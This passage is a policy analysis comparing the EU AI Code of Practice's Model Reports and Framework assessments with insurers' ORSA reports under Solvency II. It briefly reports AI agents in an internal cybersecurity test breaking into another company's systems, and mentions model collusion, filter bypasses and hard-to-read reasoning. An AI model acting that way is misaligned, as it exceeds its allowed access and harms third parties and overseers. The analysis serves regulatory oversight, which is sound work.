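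Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. A developer explains how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and what its risk modelling showed. It provides its estimates of each risk, along with every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring, and what it did to elicit the model's full abilities. It compares the scores across versions of the model and, where possible, with human performance. It must also describe the access and resources that its testing teams had, because a poor result is weaker evidence if the testers had only two days with the model.

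The developer adds at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five samples are enough to reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. Suppose a software fault made the model fail in a tenth of the runs of a hacking test, so that its score understated its ability. Five random samples would have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of including at least one faulty run. If the fault affected half the runs, the chance would be about 97%. If it affected one run in a hundred, the AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The AI Office can request more samples, and the developer must in any case include runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

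Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to describe all the safety and security mitigations, along with the limitations of the safety mitigations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to spot later. The developer then looks ahead six months and describes the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further, how future models may differ from current ones, and what new mitigations it plans.

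Under Measure 7.4, a developer includes in its Model Report any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over the publication of their findings, and the developer does not have to endorse their reports. The developer also explains its choice of any independent evaluator it used. If it used none, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one.

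Measure 7.5 covers changes that may affect how developers and the AI Office deal with systemic risk more generally. The AI Office would want to know, for instance, if a developer had found a training method that makes it much easier to train powerful models on scattered computers, because controls that depend on large data centres might stop working. The Code also gives the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which matters because some safety measures rely on reading it.

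Measures 7.2 and 7.5 seem to be the parts the AI Office needs most, because a developer allowed to deliver its full Model Report late must still send an interim version with the information in these two measures. Small and medium-sized developers can give less detail throughout, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.

### Article 306 against Measures 7.1 to 7.5

The table below compares the contents of the two reports. "Close", "partial" and "none" mean the same as in the comparison of the ORSA policy and Framework.

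| Subject | ORSA report (Article 306) | Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.5) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and conclusions | Qualitative and quantitative results, and the insurer's conclusions | Results of risk identification and analysis, and the conclusion that the risks are acceptable | Close |
| Methods and assumptions | Methods and main assumptions | How the developer ran and scored evaluations; assumptions about the model's use | Close |
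| Whether there is enough protection | Solvency needs compared with required capital and own funds | Detailed justification, including safety margins | Partial |
| Mitigations | Means other than capital, as part of solvency needs | All safety and security mitigations | Partial |
| The future | Projected capital needs, as part of the results | Development plans and new mitigations for the next six months | Partial |
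| Effects beyond the company's own risks | From 2027, effects on markets if the supervisor has required the analysis | Material changes in the systemic risk landscape | Partial |
| Risks that a standard calculation misses | Risks not reflected in the SCR, with figures if significant | No line, since there is no standard calculation | None |
| Description of what the company assessed | No line; the nearest relative is in the regular supervisory report | Architecture, training, versions, use and intended behaviour | None |
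| When the conclusion would fail | No line; the nearest relative is in the stress test results | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | None |
| How the company made its decision | No line; the nearest relative is in the ORSA record | Description of the decision to proceed and of any outside influence | None |
| Raw evidence | No line; the nearest relative is in the ORSA record | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | None |
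| Outside reports | No line | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers | None |

Two of the twelve subjects match closely, four match partially and six have no match. The close matches are in the central parts of the reports, where each company gives its results, conclusions and methods. Five of the six subjects without a match appear only in the Model Report.

The two reports match only partly on mitigations. In the earlier storm example, reinsurance could cut an insurer's possible loss from €65 million to €50 million. Article 306 does not specifically require the insurer to report both figures, although a good report would presumably include them. A developer, by contrast, must always compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk from the model at its full abilities. The AI Office can then see how much the risk depends on the mitigations, and so how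 much it matters if someone can get around the model's filters.

A developer also has to be more explicit than an insurer about what would overturn its conclusion. The Model Report should state these conditions for the AI Office. An insurer's stress tests may well contain the same information, but the supervisor has to infer it from the results. For example, if a 30% fall in share prices would bring the insurer's own funds below the SCR, its conclusion holds only for smaller falls. A supervisor could sensibly ask insurers to state the conditions as well, since this would take little extra work once the stress tests were done.

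An insurer's capital projections in the ORSA report usually cover several years, while a developer's Model Report describes only the next six months, mostly in technical terms. The shorter period makes sense given how fast models change, but the Model Report does not show whether the developer expects to be able to afford its safety work in three years.

The macroprudential analysis is insurers' closest equivalent to Measure 7.5, because both require a company to tell the authorities about effects beyond the company itself. However, an insurer does this analysis only at its supervisor's reasoned request, while a developer includes the information in every Model Report. The subject also differs, since the insurer considers how its business might affect markets and the developer explains how its model or methods might change the task of managing AI risk.

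### The ORSA record and the developer's file

Of the four ORSA documents that EIOPA requires under Guideline 3, the record of each ORSA matters most for a comparison with the Model Report. Under Guideline 5, an insurer should "evidence and document each ORSA and its outcome". The accompanying explanation adds that the record must be detailed enough for "a qualified third party" to evaluate the assessments. EIOPA does not define this phrase, but an experienced actuary from outside the company would presumably qualify. The record would not be detailed enough if such a person could not tell from it why the insurer had assumed that storms and floods tend to happen together.

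EIOPA expects the record to include an analysis of each risk and an explanation of how the insurer manages risks it does not cover with capital. It should also include a technical specification of the method, with the assumptions and the reasons for them, the reasons for choosing any confidence level, and an explanation of how the insurer assessed uncertainty in its data. The record should give the insurer's action plans, including the timing of any attempt to raise capital, and the reasons for its conclusions on continuous compliance. It should also show how the board challenged the assessment.

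Much of this has a counterpart in the Model Report. The developer's descriptions of its evaluations correspond to the insurer's technical specification, and the developer's explanation of uncertainties corresponds to the insurer's account of uncertain data. The Model Report therefore seems to give the AI Office in one document what an insurance supervisor would find partly in the ORSA report and partly in the ORSA record.

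The idea is largely right about evidence. Suppose an insurer bases its estimate of storm losses on forty years of claims. Its ORSA report has to mention the method and this main assumption. Its reasons for choosing forty years and its view of how wrong the estimate might be can stay in the record. A developer that tests a model on hacking challenges has to tell the AI Office straight away how it chose and scored them and how it tried to bring out the model's best performance. The random samples go further than even the ORSA record, because EIOPA's list for the record consists mainly of descriptions and explanations and does not require a selection of individual claims.

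The samples are probably more useful to the AI Office than individual claims would be to an insurance supervisor. One storm claim is little evidence of whether an insurer has estimated its total losses well. But an expert reading one transcript can discover that a model solved a problem by finding the answer online, or failed only because a tool was broken, and would then interpret the score differently.

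Like an insurer, a developer sends one document and keeps another. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires a developer to maintain further documentation, which the AI Office receives only on request. It includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The Model Report contains only a high-level description of the architecture, so an AI Office expert who wanted to examine the design closely would need the further documentation. However, developers have to send much more of their evidence than insurers do.

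As a result, the AI Office can question how a developer scored an evaluation as soon as it receives a Model Report, while an insurance supervisor may first have to request the ORSA record, which it can do in the same way as it can obtain the ORSA policy. Under another article of the delegated regulation, as reproduced by EIOPA, a supervisor can also require an insurer to regularly send it any other information that the board has requested or is responsible for. A supervisor dissatisfied with one company's ORSA reports could use this power to get more detail every time.

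The two files also have to meet different standards. An insurer's record must let a qualified third party evaluate the assessment, which gives its writer a clear test. Measure 10.1 requires detail on certain subjects, but it does not require that an outsider be able to follow the full reasoning. A developer does not have to compile its decisions and justifications in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

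This flexibility saves work, but a developer that assembles its reasons only after something has gone wrong may select the ones that look best in hindsight. The Code limits this risk by requiring the developer to keep track of the information all along. Even so, notes in dozens of chat threads and meeting records are harder to check for gaps than a single file the company completed at the time. The AI Office could sensibly borrow the qualified-third-party standard from insurance, perhaps as guidance on what a file under Measure 10.1 should make possible.

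Measure 10.1 requires developers to retain the detailed descriptions for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Guideline 5 sets no retention period for the ORSA record, although national law or general rules on business records may set one.

### The internal report to staff

Guideline 6 requires an insurer to communicate at least the results and conclusions of its ORSA to all relevant staff, once the board has approved them, in enough detail for the staff to take any follow-up action. For example, if the ORSA has found that the company is insuring too many houses along one stretch of coast, the people who sell and price that cover need to know because they will have to stop adding houses there.

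The Code has no direct counterpart to this internal report. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, only gives examples of what might indicate a healthy culture, such as leaders clearly communicating the Framework to staff and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand it. These examples concern the Framework, not the results for a particular model. Measure 8.2 comes closer because it requires a developer to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". This would cover the team that monitors risk but not necessarily everyone whose work depends on the findings.

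This matters mainly for colleagues who get involved later, because the engineers who test a model and build its safeguards already know a good deal about the results. Suppose a developer concludes that a model is acceptable on the assumption that it cannot send emails without a person's approval. Four months after release, a product team that took no part in the assessment decides to remove the approval step because customers find it annoying. The developer has stated the assumption in its Model Report, as Measure 7.2 requires, but the product team may never have read it. The Code requires the developer to reassess the risks before releasing such a change if it materially alters what the model can do, but somebody has to recognise that the change is important.

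EIOPA accepts that an insurer can base its ORSA report on its internal report, or submit the internal report itself if the level of detail suits the supervisor. A developer would have more trouble circulating its Model Report throughout the company, because the report describes all the security measures that protect the model from theft, and the Code requires developers to guard against threats from insiders as well as outsiders. The Code does not prevent a developer from writing a shorter version for staff, and the developer would probably need one that gives the conclusions, the conditions they depend on and what each team should do about them.

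### What the authorities and the public can read

The supervisor receives the whole ORSA report, and the AI Office receives the whole Model Report unless national security laws that apply to the developer require redactions. Developers cannot withhold information from the AI Office on grounds of commercial secrecy. The Code relies on confidentiality rules to protect them instead. According to its recitals, the AI Office will treat the information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which deals with confidentiality, and will regard a developer's future plans as subject to change. This should make it easier for developers to be frank about the next six months, because describing a plan does not commit them to it.

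Insurers also have some assurance of confidentiality, since Solvency II binds supervisors to professional secrecy. Without it, an insurer might hesitate to report that one more bad winter would leave it short of capital, for fear that customers would find out and leave. But confidentiality means that customers, journalists and researchers cannot check either report, so the quality of outside scrutiny depends almost entirely on whether the authority has the time and expertise to read what it receives.

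Under Measure 10.2, a developer publishes a summary of the Model Report, like that of the Framework, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. The developer can make the same removals as from a Framework summary, and it does not need to publish a Model Report summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's conditions.

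The words "if and insofar as necessary" leave much room for disagreement. A developer could argue that publication would add nothing to the assessment of risk because the AI Office already has the full report. Outside researchers could reply that they often find problems that developers and regulators miss, and that they need to know what the developer tested to look elsewhere. The researchers' argument seems stronger for the most capable models, because few people inside any one organisation have the expertise to judge every risk. The Code does not settle the question, but its recitals favour cooperation with academia and civil society.

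Insurers have a more regular duty to publish, since they must report publicly on their solvency and financial condition every year, whether or not anyone considers it necessary. But this report has its own required contents and is not a summary of the ORSA report, and neither Article 306 nor Guideline 3 requires the insurer to publish the conclusions of its ORSA. The supervisor can also allow an insurer to leave certain information out of the public report, in which case the insurer gives it to the supervisor in the regular supervisory report.

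Policyholders therefore get a public report every year but may learn little from it about what the insurer's board thinks of the company's risks. Under the Code, the public may never see a summary for an AI model, but any summary that is published must describe the results of the developer's own risk assessment. In this one respect, the Code gives the public something closer to the assessment itself than Solvency II does.

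### Referring to existing documents

An insurer can refer to existing documents in its ORSA report instead of repeating them, as it can in its ORSA policy. The Code similarly allows a developer to cite reports and notifications that it has already provided to the AI Office. The developer can also link to its specification of how the model should behave, or to an outside evaluator's report.

The insurer's permission is broader in one respect, because EIOPA does not limit it to documents the supervisor already has. That makes sense for the ORSA record, which stays inside the company, but it could cause problems in an ORSA report. If an insurer wrote that its main assumptions were in an internal paper on storm risk, the supervisor would have to ask for the paper before evaluating the results. Article 306 requires the report itself to "present" the methods and main assumptions, so only referring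 to a document the supervisor has never seen would probably not be enough.

The Code's narrower wording avoids this problem, but a developer might still cite last year's report on a similar model for its account of a security measure, and then change the measure without noticing that the old description no longer applies. References save the most effort when little has changed, which is also when readers are least likely to look up the original. It would help if insurers and developers gave the date and version of whatever they cite. Developers, at least, have to number and date each update of their Frameworks and Model Reports, so the AI Office should be able to identify the cited text.

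## Whole-firm and single-model assessment

An ORSA covers all the material risks of an insurance company, while a Model Report normally covers the systemic risks of one model. An insurer with twelve lines of business performs one ORSA, but a developer with twelve models on the market may have to write twelve Model Reports. At least once a year, the developer must also review whether its Framework is adequate for all its models. That review is closer to an ORSA than a Model Report is, although the developer does not have to add up its risks in it or send the review to the AI Office.

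### Why insurers assess everything together

An insurer has to consider its risks together because the same capital pays for all of them. If share prices fall in the same winter as a bad storm, the insurer has to pay the storm claims out of investments that have just lost value. EIOPA expects the estimate of overall solvency needs to reflect the risks from all the insurer's assets and liabilities, including dealings with other companies in its group and off-balance-sheet commitments. The insurer also has to consider how strongly its risks are correlated, and it can use its own estimates if they suit its business better than the correlations in the standard formula.

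A developer's models do not share a pool of capital in this way, and for some risks a total across models would mean little. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model, and would presumably choose the most capable one whose safeguards he could bypass. A second, equally capable model from the same developer would make little difference to him, unlike a second storm, which adds greatly to an insurer's losses.

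This argument is weaker for risks that arise between models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the text of the Code, lists "colluding" with other AI models among the tendencies that could lead to systemic risk. Developers also use some models to build, supervise or test others, so a flaw in one could spread to the rest. Several models may also depend on the same safeguard, so its failure would affect them all. A developer that assesses one model at a time could easily understate these problems.

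The Code partly addresses this by defining a model broadly. A developer may have many versions of the same model, with different tools, different safeguards or extra training for a particular purpose. In a risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used, including by the developer itself. A Model Report should therefore cover the risk from a version without safeguards, even if only the developer's own researchers can access it.

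The developer must decide whether each systemic risk from the model is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. Approving the cyber risk and the manipulation risk separately is not enough. But the overall judgement covers only one model, and the Code does not require a similar judgement about everything the developer has released.

### One document for several companies or models

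Insurers and developers can both combine some of their reports. An insurance group, such as a parent company with several insurers, performs a *group ORSA* in addition to the ORSAs of the individual insurers. The group ORSA has to cover the material risks from every company in the group, including companies that are not insurers and foreign insurers that do not have to perform an ORSA themselves. EIOPA wants the group to look for risks that might not show up in any one company's assessment, such as *contagion*, in which trouble at one company spreads to others. Another such risk is that capital may not be available where the group needs it. For example, a group with €50 million to spare in one subsidiary cannot use it to rescue another if local rules prevent the transfer.

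With its supervisors' approval, the group can put the group ORSA and the ORSAs of some or all of its insurers in a *single ORSA document*, provided they use the same reference date and period. When it applies for approval, the group has to list the insurers it wants to include and explain how their boards take part in the assessment and approve the outcome. Each insurer still has to do its own assessment, and the group has to show how a supervisor could separate that assessment from the others.

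A developer can write a single Model Report for several models if readers could not understand the risk assessment or the mitigations for one model without referring to the others. This would probably apply to a large model whose answers pass through a smaller model that removes dangerous content. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval, but the condition is quite narrow. A developer with five unrelated models could not combine their reports just because it had tested them all the same way. An insurance group, by contrast, needs consistent processes across its companies to get approval for a single ORSA document.

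Joint Model Reports, like group ORSAs, cover how one part of a business can affect another. But a group ORSA must include the material risks from every company the group owns, whereas joint reports are optional and cover only closely connected models. Even a developer that wrote every joint report it could might have no Model Report covering all its models.

### The Framework assessment as a counterpart to the ORSA

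The developer's nearest equivalent to an ORSA is the Framework assessment under Measure 1.3 of the Code. The developer reviews *adequacy* by considering whether the processes and measures in its Framework are appropriate for the systemic risks from its models. It must take into account how it now develops, releases and uses those models, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. It reviews *adherence* by looking for any cases since the last assessment in which it did not follow the Framework, and for the reasons. If it is at risk of failing to follow the Framework again, it must make a plan to put this right.

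A developer might expect, for example, to release a model within the year that can work on a computer for days without supervision. If the tests in its Framework last only an hour, the review of adequacy should show that it needs longer ones. The review of adherence might show that the developer skipped a round of quick evaluations in March because the testing team was busy with another release. The developer would then have to consider whether this could happen again before the next release, and perhaps hire more testers.

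These two reviews resemble two of the three parts of an ORSA. When an insurer assesses whether its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind the SCR, it checks whether a general method suits its own risks. A developer does much the same when it reviews the adequacy of its Framework, except that it wrote the method itself. The review of adherence resembles the insurer's assessment of continuous compliance, because both concern whether the company meets its requirements and will continue to meet them. However, the insurer's assessment is mostly about the future, while the developer also has to account for past lapses.

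The Framework assessment has no equivalent to the remaining part of the ORSA, the estimate of overall solvency needs. An insurer that checked its methods without working out how much capital it needed would not have performed an ORSA. A developer reviews its methods for dealing with risk but does not have to estimate the total risk. It could therefore conclude that its Framework is suitable for each of its models without estimating how much risk they pose together.

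The AI Office also learns less from a Framework assessment than a supervisor learns from an ORSA. Under Measure 1.4, the developer sends the AI Office its Framework and any updates, but not the assessment. If the assessment shows that the Framework needs updating, the developer must update it without undue delay and explain why in the changelog, so the AI Office may learn some of the results indirectly. In the example of the skipped evaluations, though, the developer could hire more testers without changing the Framework, and the AI Office might never hear about the lapse. An insurer has to report the results of every ORSA, even one that leads to no changes.

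The Code does not require a written report of the Framework assessment, although any key decisions from it belong in the documentation that a developer keeps for the AI Office. The AI Office could sensibly ask every developer for its Framework assessment each year. This would add little work, since developers must do the assessment anyway, and it would give the AI Office a regular view of each company as a whole. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are a voluntary step in this direction.

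### When the assessments take place

The table below gives the main timing rules.

| | ORSA | Framework assessment | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after the developer places a model on the market | First version by market placement; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| What calls for an extra one | A significant change in the insurer's risk profile | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the developer's adherence to it | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks |
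| When the authority receives it | Within two weeks after the insurer concludes the ORSA | No rule for the assessment; an updated Framework within five business days of confirmation | By market placement; updates within five business days of confirmation |

Guideline 14 currently sets the annual frequency of the ORSA, but the European Union has written it into the amended directive. Small and non-complex insurers and some *captives* (insurers that a company or group owns to insure its own risks) will be able to wait two years between regular ORSAs unless their supervisor wants them sooner. Like all other insurers, they must still perform an ORSA without delay if their risk profile changes significantly.

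It is unclear whether Guideline 14 will be kept. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) includes the ORSA guidelines among the 13 sets that EIOPA wants to shorten. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), which summarises the Actuarial Association of Europe's response, reports that EIOPA proposed to delete about 83 of the 294 guidelines in these sets because they were redundant or companies already followed them as a matter of course. The association warned that companies may behave consistently only because the guidelines exist. Once the directive requires an annual ORSA, that requirement no longer depends on Guideline 14. But the guideline's explanatory text gives examples of a significant change in risk profile, and without them supervisors might start to interpret the phrase differently.

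The two-week deadline is in Article 312 of the delegated regulation, as reproduced in EIOPA's *Deadlines*. Because it runs from the end of the assessment, an insurer could in theory delay its report by taking a long time to finish the assessment. But EIOPA wrote in *Q&A 1350* that submitting the report for 2016 in July 2017, more than a year after the previous one, would normally conflict with Guideline 14. EIOPA expects the board to sign off each year's ORSA by the end of December, so that the supervisor has the report by the middle of January.

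A developer can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. An insurer must carry out its regular ORSA even if it believes nothing has changed. This is a strength of the insurance rule, because a company may discover a gradual change only by doing the assessment. A developer that relies on the first exception has to be confident that nothing has changed before it does an assessment.

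### A new insurance line and new tools for a model

Companies often change their risks deliberately, and both regimes then require them to think about the consequences before they act. Suppose an insurer that covers homes and cars wants to start selling insurance against cyberattacks. As in an earlier example, it has own funds of €130 million and estimates its overall solvency needs at €118 million. The new line would need €15 million of capital if it were a separate business. To combine the two amounts, the insurer can use a formula common in insurance:

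total = √(118² + 15² + 2 × ρ × 118 × 15)

Here ρ is the correlation between losses on the new line and losses on the rest of the business. If the losses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the insurer needs about €119 million in total, which leaves €11 million to spare. If ρ is 0.5, it needs about €126 million and has €4 million left. If the losses always occur together, ρ is 1 and the total is €133 million, €3 million more than the insurer has. Whether the insurer can afford to sell cyber insurance therefore depends on how the new risk relates to its other risks, and it could not learn this by assessing the new line alone.

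The insurer has to consider these effects before it goes ahead, as with any major strategic decision, but it does not need a full ORSA for this. If the new line significantly changes the insurer's risk profile, it must then perform an extra ORSA and report the results to its supervisor.

A comparable change for a developer would be to give a released model control of a web browser, so that it can fill in forms and buy things for its users. Access to additional tools is one of the Code's examples of a change that may undermine the justification in a Model Report. If the change is material, the developer has to complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before it offers the browser to customers, but it does not have to repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The developer should send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days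 of its confirmation. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days longer, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

The developer needs a full assessment before the change, whereas the insurer can begin with a lighter one and perform the full ORSA afterwards. This difference is reasonable because an insurer usually builds up a new line of business over months and can stop selling it if the results are poor, while a developer could give millions of people access to the browser on the same day.

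The insurer's assessment is broader, however. A developer that gives the same browser to three models may have to update three Model Reports. It should consider interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk in each report, but it does not have to assess what the three models might do together, for instance if thousands of copies of each competed for the same concert tickets.

### One safeguard across several models

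The difference in scope matters more when a single failure affects several models. Suppose a developer has four models on the market and uses the same filter in all of them to block requests for help with chemical weapons. It estimates that the filter has a 1% chance of failing badly in any given year and includes this estimate in each Model Report.

If the developer had instead built four separate filters, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the four reports would contain the same figure. But sharing one filter makes it less likely that any of the models will be affected by a failure, and far more likely that all four will be affected at once. With separate filters, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, while the chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. With a shared filter, both chances are 1%.

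An expert at the AI Office could notice the problem by reading all four reports, since each must describe its model's safeguards, but the developer does not have to point it out. The developer probably could not use a joint Model Report to do so either, because a reader can understand how a filter protects one model without knowing that it protects three others.

Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter. If this materially undermines the justification for accepting the risks, the developer has to update all four Model Reports "within a reasonable amount of time". The Code sets no deadline in days, and the AI Office might receive the updates separately. If the developer no longer considers the risks acceptable, it must also act to reduce them, restricting or withdrawing the models where necessary.

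The failure could affect models that do not use the filter. Under the Code, a developer may do less work on a model that it considers similarly safe to, or safer than, a *safe reference model*, which is usually an earlier model that has passed a full assessment. If the reference model loses its status because its risks no longer seem acceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This rule takes into account that one model's assessment can depend on another's, but six months is a long time if the original assessment was badly wrong.

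The developer should consider the failure as a single problem in its Framework assessment. The Code specifically mentions safeguards becoming materially less effective as a reason to carry out an assessment early. The developer could then use different filters for different models, or test shared filters more rigorously than others. But the AI Office would learn of this only if the developer changed its Framework or the AI Office asked.

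An insurer in a similar position would deal with the whole problem in its ORSA. Suppose it has bought €15 million of reinsurance for storms, €10 million for floods and €20 million for liability claims, all from the same reinsurer. EIOPA expects it to assess how effective its reinsurance is, so it should already have considered what would happen if this reinsurer could not pay. If the reinsurer fails, the insurer loses up to €45 million of protection. It would almost certainly have to perform an extra ORSA, and its supervisor would see the combined effect in one report. A developer could, with little effort, give the AI Office something similar by listing in its Framework every safeguard that protects more than one model.

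### Harm during internal testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI described the breach in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR published an independent investigation the same month. The harm came from a test inside the company rather than a product in customer use. This raises the question of which document under the Code would have covered such a risk beforehand.

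If an agent in such a test runs on a version of a model that is already on the market, the relevant document is the Model Report. The definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and the report must describe how the developer and others use the model. The AI Office could therefore expect some discussion of what might happen if a version without safeguards escaped from a test.

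However, if the agent runs on a model that the developer has not released, there may not be a Model Report yet, because one is due only by the time the developer places the model on the market. The six-month outlook in the report on an earlier model might contain a hint, but the AI Office could not judge from a description of plans whether a particular test was safe.

The developer's duties to assess and reduce risk begin before its duty to write a Model Report. It runs its quick evaluations during development too, and it may continue developing or using the model only if it considers the risks acceptable. The Code's security measures also include isolating models in *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. The Framework should therefore contain the general method for controlling the danger from an unreleased model, but it need not include an estimate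 of that danger for the specific model.

The Framework assessment would be a natural place to examine whether the test environments were adequate, since it covers how the developer is currently developing its models as well as how it releases them. But the AI Office would not routinely receive this assessment before a breach. Its only documents dealing with the unreleased model might be the Framework, which describes a general method, and a predecessor's Model Report, which describes plans for the next six months.

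The AI Office should learn of a breach much sooner. A developer must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is normally due within five days after the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so the five days would have ended on 25 July. The initial report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The AI Office therefore gets a detailed account of what happened, but too late to question the test.

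A developer may also have to update a released model's Model Report after a serious incident involving a similar model. The Code defines similar models as ones with materially similar abilities, tendencies and access to tools. If the incident involves an unreleased model that is only slightly more capable than one on the market, the developer may well have to update the existing report. If the unreleased model is far more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, it may not be similar to any released model, and the developer might have no Model Report to update.

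The ORSA does not have this gap, because it covers everything an insurer does, including work that has not led to a product. Suppose an insurer tests a new claims-payment program on what its staff believe is a copy of the payment system, but the copy is connected to the real bank accounts and the program pays out €4 million by mistake. If the risk of such errors is material, it belongs in the ORSA even though the program is still in testing, and EIOPA expects the insurer to consider weaknesses in its systems and controls. If the program had instead broken into another company's systems, the ORSA would cover the compensation the insurer might owe and the damage to its reputation, but it might not cover much of the harm to the other company.

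## Capital needs and risk acceptance criteria

In both reports, a company has to show that it has enough protection against its risks. An insurer does this largely in euros, and one of the amounts it must cover is a minimum set by law. A developer compares its model with limits it set itself and may describe the remaining risk in words. The developer also has to leave a safety margin, which is similar to an insurer's capital but serves only part of its purpose.

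### The legal minimum for insurers

Article 101 of the directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the SCR at the *Value-at-Risk* of an insurer's basic own funds (the main part of its own funds) with 99.5% confidence over one year. Value-at-Risk is a common measure of loss in finance. Here, it is the loss that the insurer should expect to exceed in only one year out of 200.

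If an insurer simulates the coming year 10,000 times and loses more than €100 million in exactly 50 of those runs, its SCR is €100 million. The size of the losses beyond that threshold does not affect the SCR, which would be the same whether the insurer lost €110 million or €1 billion in each of the 50 runs.

The standard also sounds stricter than it is because it covers only one year. If an insurer only just met its SCR every year, and each year's losses were independent, the chance of losses exceeding its capital at least once in ten years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. A board that wants the company to last for decades may well decide to hold more capital than the SCR requires.

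Article 101 requires insurers to calculate the SCR on the assumption that they will stay in business, so it covers the new policies they expect to sell over the next 12 months as well as existing ones. The calculation includes underwriting, market, credit and operational risks. Operational risk includes legal risks but not damage to the insurer's reputation or the results of bad strategic decisions. The SCR therefore has no separate amount for reputational damage, but its underwriting part may cover some of the consequences, such as customers cancelling their policies.

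Insurers must calculate the SCR at least once a year and hold enough eligible own funds to cover the last SCR they reported, according to EIOPA's *Frequency of calculation*, the rulebook page for Article 102. They must also monitor both amounts on an ongoing basis.

### The insurer's own estimate

To assess its overall solvency needs, an insurer starts from its own list of material risks and decides whether to cover each one with capital, reduce it by other means, or both. If it uses other means, such as reinsurance, EIOPA expects it to explain which risks they address and why it chose them. The insurer also has to consider whether its own funds would absorb losses when needed, and whether its plans for raising more are realistic.

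Guideline 9 allows an insurer to value its assets and liabilities differently from the way Solvency II normally requires. The insurer must explain why its method better reflects its risks and estimate how much the change affects the result. For example, if an insurer valued its bonds at the price it had paid, the supervisor could use the estimate to see whether the insurer would be short of capital at market prices. EIOPA does not accept a different method chosen only to save effort.

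An insurer's own estimate of its capital needs can lead to a different conclusion from the SCR. For example, suppose an insurer has own funds of €150 million, an SCR of €100 million and overall solvency needs of €125 million. Its own estimate is higher than the SCR because it plans over five years and wants a good credit rating. The board has also decided that own funds should never fall below 130% of the SCR.

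In its ORSA, the insurer tests the effect of a severe storm and a fall in share prices in the same year. Its own funds would drop to €118 million. Reinsurance would also become more expensive, so the insurer would have to keep more of its risk, raising its SCR to €110 million and its overall solvency needs to €137 million.

| € million | Before the stress | After the stress |
|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 150 | 118 |
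| SCR | 100 | 110 |
| Own funds as a percentage of SCR | 150% | 107% |
| Minimum under the board's limit | 130 | 143 |
| Overall solvency needs | 125 | 137 |
| Surplus over the SCR | 50 | 8 |
| Surplus or shortfall against the board's limit | 20 | −25 |
| Surplus or shortfall against overall solvency needs | 25 | −19 |

The insurer would still meet the legal requirement, with €8 million to spare, but it would be €25 million short of the board's limit and €19 million short of what it thinks it needs. A supervisor who looked only at the 107% would not know that the insurer's own board would consider it undercapitalised.

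In its ORSA report, the insurer would therefore write that it has enough capital today and would still comply with the law after this stress, but would miss both of its own targets. It should also explain how it would respond. It might cancel a €12 million dividend included in the projection and spend €2 million on extra reinsurance that would reduce the SCR to €98 million and its overall solvency needs to €124 million. Own funds would then be €128 million, just enough to meet the board's limit of €127.4 million and €4 million more than the insurer's estimate of its overall solvency needs.

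This plan would work only if the insurer could still buy the reinsurance. EIOPA expects an insurer that relies on such actions to consider what could prevent them from working in a crisis. After a severe storm, reinsurers might raise their prices sharply or refuse to sell. If the insurer planned to raise new capital instead, it would have to consider that other insurers might be seeking capital at the same time.

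### Tiers, risk estimates and margins

Developers have no equivalent of the SCR. They write their own acceptance criteria in the Framework and apply them to each model. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, they must define systemic risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add other factors, such as what it tends to do or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Developers can use other criteria for a risk that does not suit tiers, but they must use tiers for the four risks that every developer has to assess.

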